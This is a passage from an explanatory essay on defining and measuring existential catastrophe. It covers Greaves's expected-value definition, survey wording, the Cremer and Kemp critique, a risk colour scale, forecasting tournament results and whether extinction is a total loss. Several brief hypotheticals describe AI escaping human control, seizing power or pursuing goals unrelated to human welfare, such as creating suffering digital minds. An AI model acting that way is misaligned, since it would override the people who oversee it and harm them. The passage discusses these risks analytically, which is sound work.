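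Greaves considers this definition reasonable but thinks it has some odd consequences. Suppose you help someone across the road. The small delay changes which people meet and which children they have, and a century later someone who would otherwise never have been born establishes a permanent dictatorship. Under this definition, your good deed was an existential catastrophe. She calls that "arguably a little strange" but not obviously harmful, because it doesn't imply that anyone should spend money on preventing good deeds. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and not helping might have led to something equally bad.

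One way to avoid the oddity would be to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings were part of the Boxing Day tsunami. But most of the harm of an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future that follows, so this rule would also exclude the main examples. Another way is to require that the harm was reasonably predictable. Greaves points out that, with this requirement, it may be more natural to look forward and define the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, much as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do.

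In simplified notation, the forward-looking version makes an event *C* an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > *α* × (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*])

where *V* is value, *X* is immediate and painless extinction, and *α* is the threshold. The event has to do more than a fraction *α* of the damage that extinction would do. If the future is worth 50 on average and extinction leaves nothing, a threshold of 90% means that the event must lower expected value below 5. With a threshold of 50%, it must fall below 25.

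The two versions can classify the same war differently. The hypothetical war in the last section had a 10% chance of ending in extinction or a permanent loss of industry, and it reduced the future's expected value by about 15.5%. Under the forward-looking version, the war isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold, although it carries a 10% risk of one. Under the backward-looking version, it would be an existential catastrophe if it did end in one of those two outcomes.

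### Which probabilities to use

A forward-looking definition needs probabilities, and Greaves considers where they should come from. The definition shouldn't just track how somebody's expectations change over time, because a bad day that made a person far more pessimistic about humanity would then count as an existential catastrophe. Human extinction would not count as one, since nobody would be left to become more pessimistic.

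She prefers evidential probability, which is how likely something is given a person's evidence, whether or not they have worked it out correctly. We then suppose that the event happens and see how expected value changes. As the earlier example of the harmless war showed, we should count only changes the event would cause, not changes due to what it would reveal.

Greaves illustrates the difference with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim, and a resistance movement keeps hoping to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. If the resistance discovered this, its members' expectations for the future would collapse. A definition based on how expectations change with such news would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it better to say that the catastrophe happened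 at the takeover and the discovery only informed people of it. Her method gives that answer because learning about the regime's technology doesn't make the regime more permanent.

Greaves's method has difficulty with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship had taken power in 2010, the evidence in 2023 would include that fact. Supposing that the takeover happened would change nothing, so under her method it would seem not to be a catastrophe. One reply is to use the evidence from just before the takeover. Greaves notes that philosophers of science face a similar problem when a theory explains facts that were already known, and she expects whatever solves that problem to work here too.

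The alternative is objective chance, a probability that depends on the situation rather than on anyone's evidence. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks a statement like that could describe a real feature of the political situation, even if the movements of every particle were determined. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is a large fall in expected value as the chances change over time. The secret dictatorship is then easy to classify, since its chance of lasting was high whether or not anyone knew. But physics, psychology and political science might each give different chances for the same event, and someone would have to choose which to use. Greaves prefers evidential probability mainly because it avoids this complication, though she thinks others could reasonably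 choose differently.

### Whether "potential" adds anything

Bostrom and Ord both write about potential rather than expected value. Greaves tries several meanings of "potential" to see whether the difference matters.

Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. She thinks this meaning fails because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there would be an inconceivably small chance that random quantum events reassembled every human. This meaning would also exclude a dictatorship like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, which leaves a slight chance of escape, even though the definition is meant to cover exactly that kind of event. The same argument counts against reading ALLFED's question this way.

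Humanity's potential could instead mean how well things would go on average if humanity always took the best course open to it. Ord discusses this option. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are dangerous because humanity probably won't take the best course. A definition that assumes wise behaviour from then on excludes some of the dictatorships that people most want to prevent.

Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that dropping the word from the definition would be less confusing. If she is right, the yes-or-no view and ALLFED's percentages are based on the same quantity. They differ in whether they apply a cut-off to it and how they treat temporary harm.

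Greaves includes permanence in her preferred definition, and she describes a case that this excludes. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. But the realistic dangers all lower the value of the whole future, and requiring permanence keeps attention on them. She admits that this narrows the definition for practical reasons, since the torture would be just as bad even though it ended.

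### How much is "drastic"?

A cut-off of 50% or 90% can't be exact, but Greaves sees no problem with that because the concept itself is vague. Many useful categories have vague edges. Cumulative losses are a bigger problem for a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and two separate catastrophes each destroy 70% of the value that remains. Together they leave 9% of the original value, so humanity has lost more than 90% of its potential even though neither catastrophe counts as existential. Treating the two as one long event seems fair if the first caused the second, but if they were unrelated, it would look like an ad hoc fix.

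The word "drastic" has also caused disagreement in a survey. In his 2021 survey "Existential risk from AI", Rob Bensinger asked researchers who work on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". He meant a large relative loss but did not specify how large.

When a reader asked where the line was, Bensinger answered that losing 10% of humanity's total potential would qualify as existential. Losing 0.1% would be very bad, he said, but not quite existential. The reader replied that some people would consider a future with 90% of the possible value "basically an existential win". Another reader thought "drastically" naturally meant a reduction to much less than half, and cited Ord's remark about how little should remain. Bensinger conceded that his reading might be unusual but still found it more useful. He said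 he had more often needed to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than a 90% loss from a 40% one.

The choice of reading could make a large difference to someone's answer. A researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will destroy more than nine tenths of the future's value, and a further 15% chance that it will destroy between one tenth and nine tenths. The researcher would answer 10% on the strict reading and 25% on Bensinger's. He didn't think the ambiguity mattered much in practice, because many AI catastrophes would be extreme enough to count on any reading. If AI failures almost always destroyed 98% or more of the value, both readings would give nearly the same number. He also reported that no respondent had expressed confusion, but this is weaker evidence because people can misread a question without noticing.

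The readers suggested that Bensinger could have stated a percentage, or asked for the probability of losing at least 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. They also suggested asking what fraction of the future's value researchers expected to be lost, which is close to what ALLFED asked. Asking about several thresholds would probably be the most informative, because it would show whether a respondent expected a few extreme losses or many moderate ones. However, one reader worried that answers to the first threshold would influence the rest.

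AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, has avoided the word "drastically" by asking about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question describes events instead of an amount of value, so respondents don't have to estimate what the future would be worth. But it covers a different set of outcomes. If AI took control from humans and built a wonderful civilization, that could count as severe disempowerment with little loss of value. Most of the value might also be lost without anyone being disempowered in the relevant sense, if humans kept control and used AI to preserve cruel values forever. As Greaves discusses, a definition that describes particular events can be more informative, but it relies on its author's beliefs about which events would be bad.

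### Futures that survive but differ in value

The most far-reaching objection to a two-way split is that the futures on the "okay" side could differ enormously in value. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for improving these futures in his 2025 essays *Better Futures*. As an invented example, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, and the futures in which it survives achieve on average 20% of the best attainable value. The expected value of the future is then 18% of the best attainable. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise this to 20%. Raising the average value of the futures in which humanity survives to 30% would instead bring it to 27%, a gain more than four times as large.

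In a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants voted on whether an additional person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by making the futures in which we survive more valuable. They explained their votes in *Discussion Thread*.

Several voters favoured better futures because they doubted that survival alone would be worth much. One feared we might treat digital minds as we now treat farm animals. Another thought machines would probably follow instructions, and the greater danger was governments or companies using them to lock humanity into a dystopia. A few expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction could make things worse.

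Others were less sure that the question described a real choice. The debate's organizers had defined "we" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and survived, that might not count as extinction. One voter said they ignored this definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. An organizer then proposed counting the AI as a survivor only if it was conscious or morally valuable. Someone asked what would happen if a small part of the AI had a small amount of moral value. Distinguishing survival from extinction would then again require a threshold for how much value was enough.

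Defenders of the yes-or-no view can answer part of the objection by pointing out that their category covers more than extinction. It includes what Bostrom calls flawed realization, in which a civilization survives but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have had. Much of the work on better futures therefore already counts as reducing existential risk. One participant in the debate made this point, and another said they would have leaned toward agreeing if the statement had said "existential" instead of "extinction".

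How much this reply covers depends on the baseline. Bostrom compares flawed realization with what humanity could have achieved. If the best future is worth 100 and humanity ends up with 10, it has fallen far short by that comparison, and the outcome would also count under Bensinger's question. But if 10 was all that anyone could reasonably have expected from the start, no event has lowered expected value, so there was no existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition.

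Even with Bostrom's baseline, the two-way split works well only if the values of possible futures cluster near the extremes. If nearly all futures are worth either less than 5% or more than 90% of the best one, it hardly matters where the line between the groups is, and avoiding the bad group is most of the task. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a line at 10% puts a future worth 11% in the same category as one worth 99%. Nobody has shown which distribution is closer to the truth.

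Defenders can also argue that we have little idea how to turn a future with 60% of its possible value into one with 80%. Several voters who favoured preventing extinction gave this reason. One of them accepted that a gain from 98% to 99% is worth as much as a gain from 0% to 1%, but thought that extinction was one of the very few things whose effects would last through much of the future. Another pointed out that people a century ago would have aimed for a future that now seems bad, and that preventing extinction is at least good on most moral views.

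This is a serious argument against trying to improve values by ordinary persuasion, because later generations can undo the improvement. It has less force against ALLFED's fifth route. If AGI could preserve a society's values indefinitely, a moderate change for the worse just before it did so could last as long as extinction would.

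## The view that deaths and collapse should be counted without valuing the future

Both views described so far measure a catastrophe by the value it takes from the future, so someone first has to judge what makes a future valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, want to keep that judgement out of the definition of risk. They think researchers can study how likely catastrophes and extinction are without agreeing on which futures would be good. They want that question debated separately, by many more people.

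### Whose values the definition contains

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable for people to become posthuman. Total utilitarianism is the view that more total well-being is always better, which makes a huge future population of happy beings enormously important. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp describe the outlook as an ideal type, since few authors endorse every part of it.

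Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is that Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Under his definition, extinction in a nuclear war would qualify, and so would a billion years in which people lived sustainably and as equals without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this unintuitive, but their evidence is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Neither result shows what the public thinks of the billion-year society, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They also accept that an unusual view can be correct, but object to a whole field relying on one.

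Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify the threats to our potential until we know what it is. They add that Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe without explaining why a good future needs farming, cities or writing. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent. The same objection applies to ALLFED's list.

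The objection has less force against Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, because any ethical theory could supply the "value" in "expected value". Cremer and Kemp agree that the definition is neutral in principle, but they argue that in practice researchers supply their own values without mentioning or even noticing it. Bostrom's value commitments are at least easy to see and reject.

They propose dividing the field into four inquiries:

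- **Extinction ethics:** what would be good or bad about human extinction.
- **Existential ethics:** which forms of society are good or bad, both now and in the far future.
- **Catastrophic risks:** what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- **Extinction risks:** what makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

The two inquiries into risk suit scientific methods better than the two inquiries into ethics. Mixing the two kinds of inquiry has already misled people. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that risk analysis will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden, but write that precise definitions and openly stated assumptions can make it less so.

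### Describing paths without ranking them

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, show what a mostly descriptive account of the far future could look like. They sort the paths civilization might take into four classes:

- **Status quo:** civilization stays broadly as it is into the distant future.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it significant harm.
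- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical:** it expands beyond Earth.

A path can belong to more than one class, since a technological breakthrough could end in catastrophe or make it possible to settle space. Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years at most, and they expect civilization to die out or transform itself long before then.

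They divide catastrophes into those that cause extinction, those that leave survivors with neither agriculture nor industry, and those that leave agriculture but no industry. Survivors might remain in that condition, recover, or suffer another catastrophe. These categories resemble the first three losses on ALLFED's list, except that they refer to farming where the list refers to cities. There is no separate category for worse values.

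Baum and colleagues draw these paths as lines on a graph, with time along the bottom. They deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled because it could stand for population, economic output or something else. The choice of measure can change the lines a great deal. If a catastrophe killed half of all people and the survivors lived as well as before, total well-being would fall by half, while average well-being would stay the same. Including animals could change the lines even more. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues consider it plausible that factory farming causes enough suffering to make the total value of the present world negative.

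So someone has to decide what to plot, and Baum and colleagues say this can depend on ethics. Using their classes only postpones that judgement. Even the term "catastrophe" involves a small judgement, because they define it by harm, though hardly anyone would dispute that a nuclear war is harmful.

### A scale with extinction at its centre

Other researchers have tried to make risks comparable by relating them all to human extinction. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) argues that definitions based on lost potential are arbitrary and make existential risks unmeasurable. It notes that even ageing could count as one of the worst losses of potential. Denkenberger co-wrote the paper shortly before ALLFED began its survey, and he may have thought a rough guess was still better than none.

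Their scale is modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids. It has six colours, each matched to a level of preventive action that two other researchers, Tonn and Stiefel, had proposed.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Matching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | None |
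| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects as large as the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10% to 100% | AI that people cannot control | Rationing and strict regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis about to become a world war | An economy organized around survival |

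Most of the bands are wide because Turchin and Denkenberger think researchers can estimate these probabilities only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. A government would also respond to a 5% chance of an asteroid impact much as it would to a 25% chance.

A second version of the scale covers catastrophes of different sizes. The smallest kills more than a billion people. The larger ones are, in increasing order, the collapse of civilization, human extinction, the end of all life on Earth, and the destruction of every civilization in the visible universe. A smaller catastrophe can have the same colour as a larger one if it is more likely. For example, a 10% agricultural shortfall is orange, like full-scale nuclear war.

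Turchin and Denkenberger guess that a global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to human extinction, and that the collapse of civilization has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They also quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That is at least a hundred times lower than their 1%, although their figure also allows for later disasters that the first might set off.

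The scale's colours depend on judgement as well as on uncertain facts about how likely each catastrophe is to cause extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger rank the end of all life above human extinction, partly because no other civilization could then arise on Earth, and this ranking involves a judgement about which futures are worth having. They also let experts adjust a colour for urgency or for how preventable a risk is, with few fixed rules, so two experts could agree on every probability and still choose different colours.

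### A tournament with population thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute used simpler definitions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of 8 billion, that is at least 800 million deaths. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

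The exact thresholds are arbitrary. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, so it falls far short of a catastrophe in this sense. A population of 4,900 would count as extinct even if its descendants later numbered in the billions. Baum and colleagues report estimates of the smallest viable human population that range from 150 to 40,000, so no single threshold could reliably separate groups that would die out from groups that would recover. But people who use the threshold of 5,000 are all estimating the probability of the same event, so a utilitarian and someone who cares nothing for future generations mean the same thing if they both put the chance of extinction at 2%.

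According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. They included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They discussed their forecasts in four stages, and the organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The main results appeared in 2023, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

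| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

In percentage points, the two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. Even on nuclear war, specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views after months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The groups therefore still disagreed widely about facts when the question left out values.

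The panel also wasn't representative. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has funded and promoted much of the work on existential risk. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. So Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a narrow group of researchers could apply to probabilities as well as to values.

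The wording of a question can change people's answers even when its definitions are precise. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave odds, such as "1 in 10,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought that this affected the tournament's participants much less, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this when he wrote.

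### What forecasters can and cannot score

Anyone can check the answer to a question about a population or a date once the date arrives, but the wait can be long, and if humanity goes extinct nobody will be left to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes.

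The tournament therefore included many short-run questions. The organizers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and could score those predictions immediately. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, but predicting what other people believe is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. One was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and experts had given it 8.6%. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, so a perfect forecast scores 0. Both groups did badly under this rule, though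 the experts would score slightly better, at about 0.84 compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. They underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. They beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100, so the results so far give little reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more. The next group of questions comes due in 2030.

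Even waiting until 2100 might do little to settle whose forecasts were better. The median superforecaster put the chance that humanity survives until then at 99%, and the median expert put it at 94%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1.

### Two wars with the same death toll

Suppose two possible nuclear wars would each kill 4 billion people within five years. After one, the survivors' descendants rebuild cities and industry within 200 years and carry on much as before. After the other, a few hundred million people go on living by farming, but nobody ever rebuilds cities or industry. Under the tournament's definitions, both wars are catastrophes but not extinctions, and they rank equally by number of deaths.

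Most people would probably consider the war with permanent collapse worse, and anyone who thinks most of the future's value depends on technology would consider it enormously worse. Counting deaths over a longer period doesn't fix the ranking. A recovered world of 8 billion people who live for 80 years on average has about 100 million deaths a year, while a collapsed world of 400 million people who live for 40 years has 10 million. Recovery would look ten times as deadly because more people would be alive. Counting only early deaths would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which deaths are early and how many centuries to include.

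Another option is to record more than deaths. Baum and colleagues would draw the two wars as different lines, and Turchin and Denkenberger would put them in different size classes. Cremer and Kemp recommend asking how much an event raises the overall likelihood of human extinction. The war with permanent collapse is worse in one respect by this measure, because a small population of farmers would be more vulnerable to a supervolcano. But Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for extinction from natural causes, far below the tournament experts' 6% by 2100 from all causes. Farmers who could never again build advanced weapons or AI might be safer for many centuries than a recovered industrial society. Recovery could therefore be the worse result when judged by extinction risk over that period.

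Defenders of valuation can argue that it is impossible to set priorities without valuing the future. A charity might have to choose between storing seeds, tools and manuals, so that a collapse would not be permanent, and building shelters that would save 10 million people during the war. The stored supplies might save none of the 4 billion, so their benefit would not appear in a death count. To choose, the charity has to decide how much recovery is worth compared with 10 million lives. If it refuses to decide and funds the shelters, it has in effect valued recovery at nothing. Baum and colleagues likewise hold that evaluating actions that affect the far future requires ethical theory as well as facts.

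Cremer and Kemp could accept most of this argument. They don't propose that a death count should settle what to fund, and their four inquiries include the ethics of different societies. They want researchers to state their valuations openly and let more people judge them. For ALLFED's question, this would mean publishing the probability of each outcome separately from the share of value it would destroy. A reader who thought that losing industry alone would destroy 30% of the future's value rather than 99% could then change that one figure in the earlier invented table for a large war, lowering the total loss from about 15.5% to 12%.

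Cremer and Kemp would also open the decision to citizens' assemblies and a more diverse group of researchers. They argue that the public will bear the risks, that diverse groups tend to make better judgements, and that ordinary voters would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. But an assembly can only include people who are alive now, and the two wars differ almost entirely in what happens to people born later. Surveys haven't yet established how much weight the public gives to those people. In the surveys Cremer and Kemp cite, support for adding people to the future varied with the context.

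## Whether human extinction is a total loss

Extinction seems to be the only loss on ALLFED's list that nobody needs to estimate. If no people are left, humanity can achieve nothing more, so most respondents would presumably put the loss at 100% and judge the other losses against it.

Human extinction is a total loss by Greaves's definition, because she measures the value of humanity's future by what immediate extinction would take away. But ALLFED's preamble refers to "Earth-derived civilization", which could exist without humans. And if the future would have been bad on balance, losing it wouldn't be a loss of value.

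### Machines and other descendants

Denkenberger and colleagues count posthumans and AIs among humanity's descendants. Under that definition, *Homo sapiens* could go extinct without humanity losing its potential, for example if people altered themselves over a few thousand years until they were no longer the same species.

Extinction caused by an AI is harder to classify. In the AI half of their model, Denkenberger and colleagues describe an AGI that might remake the surface of the Earth, and potentially the galaxy, to suit whatever goal it had. Something humanity had made would then be spreading through space. They still treat this as a catastrophe, presumably because they expect little of value to come of it. Whether they are right depends on whether the AI, or any minds it created, had experiences that mattered, and on what those experiences were like.

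Minds that exist after human extinction might have terrible experiences. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) points out that an AI with goals unrelated to ours could create many digital minds as tools and ignore their welfare. If those minds suffered enough, the result would be worse than an empty universe, and this kind of extinction would be a loss of more than 100%.

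Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists now argue that humanity has "final" value, meaning that its existence matters for its own sake as well as for the welfare of future lives. On this view, human extinction would always involve some loss, even if humanity's successors lived happy lives.

### Another intelligent species

Other animals would survive most kinds of human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list cosmic catastrophes, some uses of nanotechnology, and AI with the wrong goals as exceptions. A successor species is therefore a realistic possibility after a nuclear winter, but much less so after an AI takeover.

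Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, breaks the question into three probabilities:

- *p*₁, that humans avoid extinction and "transcend oblivion", which roughly means lasting indefinitely;
- *p*₂, that intelligent life evolves again if humans die out;
- *p*₃, that the new species then succeeds where humans failed, if it has enough time.

Extinction would be preferable only if *p*₂ × *p*₃ were greater than *p*₁. Since *p*₃ can't exceed 100%, a successor could never make up for our extinction if *p*₂ were smaller than *p*₁. Tonn concludes that humans are the best bet for life on Earth.

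The same three numbers give a rough percentage for the loss. If the new species' success would be worth as much as ours, and we ignore successors that might follow some later human extinction, the loss is 1 − (*p*₂ × *p*₃)/*p*₁. When the two species are equally good at surviving, this is 1 − *p*₂, so a 40% chance that intelligence evolves again would make human extinction a 60% loss.

Nobody knows *p*₂, and the history of life can support a high or a low figure. According to dates used by the astronomer David Kipping and reported by Live Science, Earth became habitable about 4.21 billion years ago, and clear evidence of life appears about 745 million years later. But *Homo sapiens* emerged only in the last half-million years. A contributor to the forum discussion of *Not all x-risk is the same* says Earth has about 500 million years left before the brightening Sun makes it much less habitable.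 The contributor doubts that this is enough time if large mammals suffer as the dinosaurs did, and wonders whether a new species would find enough accessible fossil fuel.

Time may be the smaller worry, because evolution wouldn't have to start again from microbes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly 6 million years ago, and the 500 million years available is more than 80 times as long. If every large land animal died, a better comparison would be the 66 million years since the asteroid impact that is the leading explanation for the dinosaurs' extinction. The time available is still more than seven times as long. However, both comparisons come from the only lineage known to have produced a technological species, so they show that such a species can evolve quickly but not how often this happens.

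The quality of the new civilization matters as well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz model this by dividing a future into the good and the bad it contains. Let *G* and *B* be the amounts in the human future, and *R* the ratio *G*/*B*. They assume that another civilization's ratio would be *r* times ours and its total amount of good and bad *a* times ours, with *r* and *a* both between 0 and 1. If such a civilization arises with probability *p*, then

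E[value if humans go extinct] = *p* × *a* × (*G* + *B*) × (*rR* − 1)/(*rR* + 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human future would contain 80 units of good and 20 of bad, for a net value of 60. Suppose also that if humans went extinct, there would be a 30% chance of a successor with half our ratio of good to bad and half our total of good and bad combined. The successor's future would have a net value of about 17, which the 30% chance reduces to an expected value of 5, so human extinction would be a 92% loss. If the successor's ratio were only a fifth of ours, it would produce more bad than good, and the loss would be about 103%.

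Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend the assumption that *r* is at most 1 by arguing that our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so other humans are more likely to share them than non-humans are. Several people who read their draft disagreed, and thought their own values would turn out not to depend on anything specifically human. The model also covers civilizations from other planets, which might settle the space humans left empty. These wouldn't count under ALLFED's wording, because they don't come from Earth.

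### Whether the future is worth having

Everything so far has assumed that a future with humans would be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it probably would be, but they reach no clear answer by extrapolating from the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live in factory farms, where their lives are probably bad, and the vast numbers of small wild animals may experience more suffering than pleasure. In their rough model of humans and animals spreading into space, total welfare is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

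Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what powerful future beings might want, which could be what we would want after careful reflection, something unrelated, or the exact opposite. They think the opposite is by far the least likely. An AI that cared only about making paperclips, for example, would have no particular dislike of happy lives. Beings who shared our values would deliberately create a great deal of good, while any harm done by indifferent beings would mostly be a side effect. Good futures could therefore contain more value than bad ones destroy, even if most futures weren't good.

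They also consider the argument that survival keeps a choice open, since wiser descendants could decide not to settle space if it looked harmful. They find that this adds little, because the descendants who would do the most damage, such as indifferent or malicious ones, are the least likely to hold back for moral reasons. In a model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, keeping the choice open was worth only 0.07.

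The strongest reply comes from the asymmetric, or suffering-focused, views that Rozendal discusses. On the stricter versions, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony, and in a settled galaxy even a small fraction of people living in torment could number in the trillions. Simply adding up happiness and suffering also leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A world of flawless, happy lives would be worse than a world with a huge number of tortured people, provided the second also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Anyone who can't accept this has some reason to doubt that happiness and suffering belong on a single scale.

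Another reply, which doesn't depend on giving suffering priority, is that a very good future may require many things to go right, including minds that are conscious, free and able to care about more than one thing, while a very bad one may result from indifference alone. Factory farming arose because people wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Digital minds could be even easier to ignore than animals. In a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues likewise describe why reducing the risk of extinction could do more harm than good in expectation.

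Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that space settlement would have negative expected value on strongly suffering-focused views. But they add that a successor civilization might be even worse than ours, and that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Using what they call "wild guesses", they calculate that humanity could reduce up to twice as much suffering as it created. Their overall case also rests on the side effects of trying to prevent extinction, such as preventing smaller catastrophes and increasing cooperation between countries, which would be good even if survival itself were neutral.

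The strictest suffering-focused views are hard to accept because they imply that an empty universe would be better than almost any populated one, even one where nearly everybody was glad to be alive. The worry about indifference is harder to dismiss. It depends on how future beings will treat minds that have no power over them, and humanity's treatment of animals is a bad sign. A future whose expected value is positive but much lower than enthusiasts suppose seems at least as plausible as one whose expected value is negative. But as Sentience Institute points out, the case for prioritizing extinction risk relies on the value of survival and space settlement being *highly* positive.

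The possibility of a bad future does not change the percentage lost to extinction as long as the future's average value is positive. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth −50. The average is 70, and extinction destroys all of it, so the loss is still 100%. If the average were below zero, extinction would be a gain. The possibility of a bad future does make other losses larger as percentages. A war that lowered the average by 7 points would be a 7% loss if the future were worth 100, but a 10% loss if it were worth 70.

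Denkenberger and colleagues think preventing existential catastrophes is unlikely to be harmful overall. They also see no obvious reason why such harm would affect resilient foods more than AGI safety, or the reverse, so they consider only net-positive effects. This is reasonable for deciding which of the two does more per dollar, but it doesn't help someone who expects a bad future decide whether to fund either of them for the sake of the long run.

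### How bad people think extinction is

Extinction would be terrible even for someone who gave no weight to future lives. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* supports this by pointing to the 7.6 billion people alive when it appeared, all of whom would die early. On that view, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would be roughly 80% as bad as extinction, but it would be close to 0% as bad if only the long-run future counted and the survivors fully recovered.

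Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested which of these views is closer to what people think. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Their version had three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. They described anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

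Parfit thought the difference between most people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and most people dying. He correctly expected most people to disagree. In a British sample, only 23% of those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst found extinction uniquely bad. The rest treated the death of 80% of people as more than half as bad as the death of everyone.

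Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. The last version described that future as very long and "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression, and stated that humanity would reach it even after losing 80% of its people.

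| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
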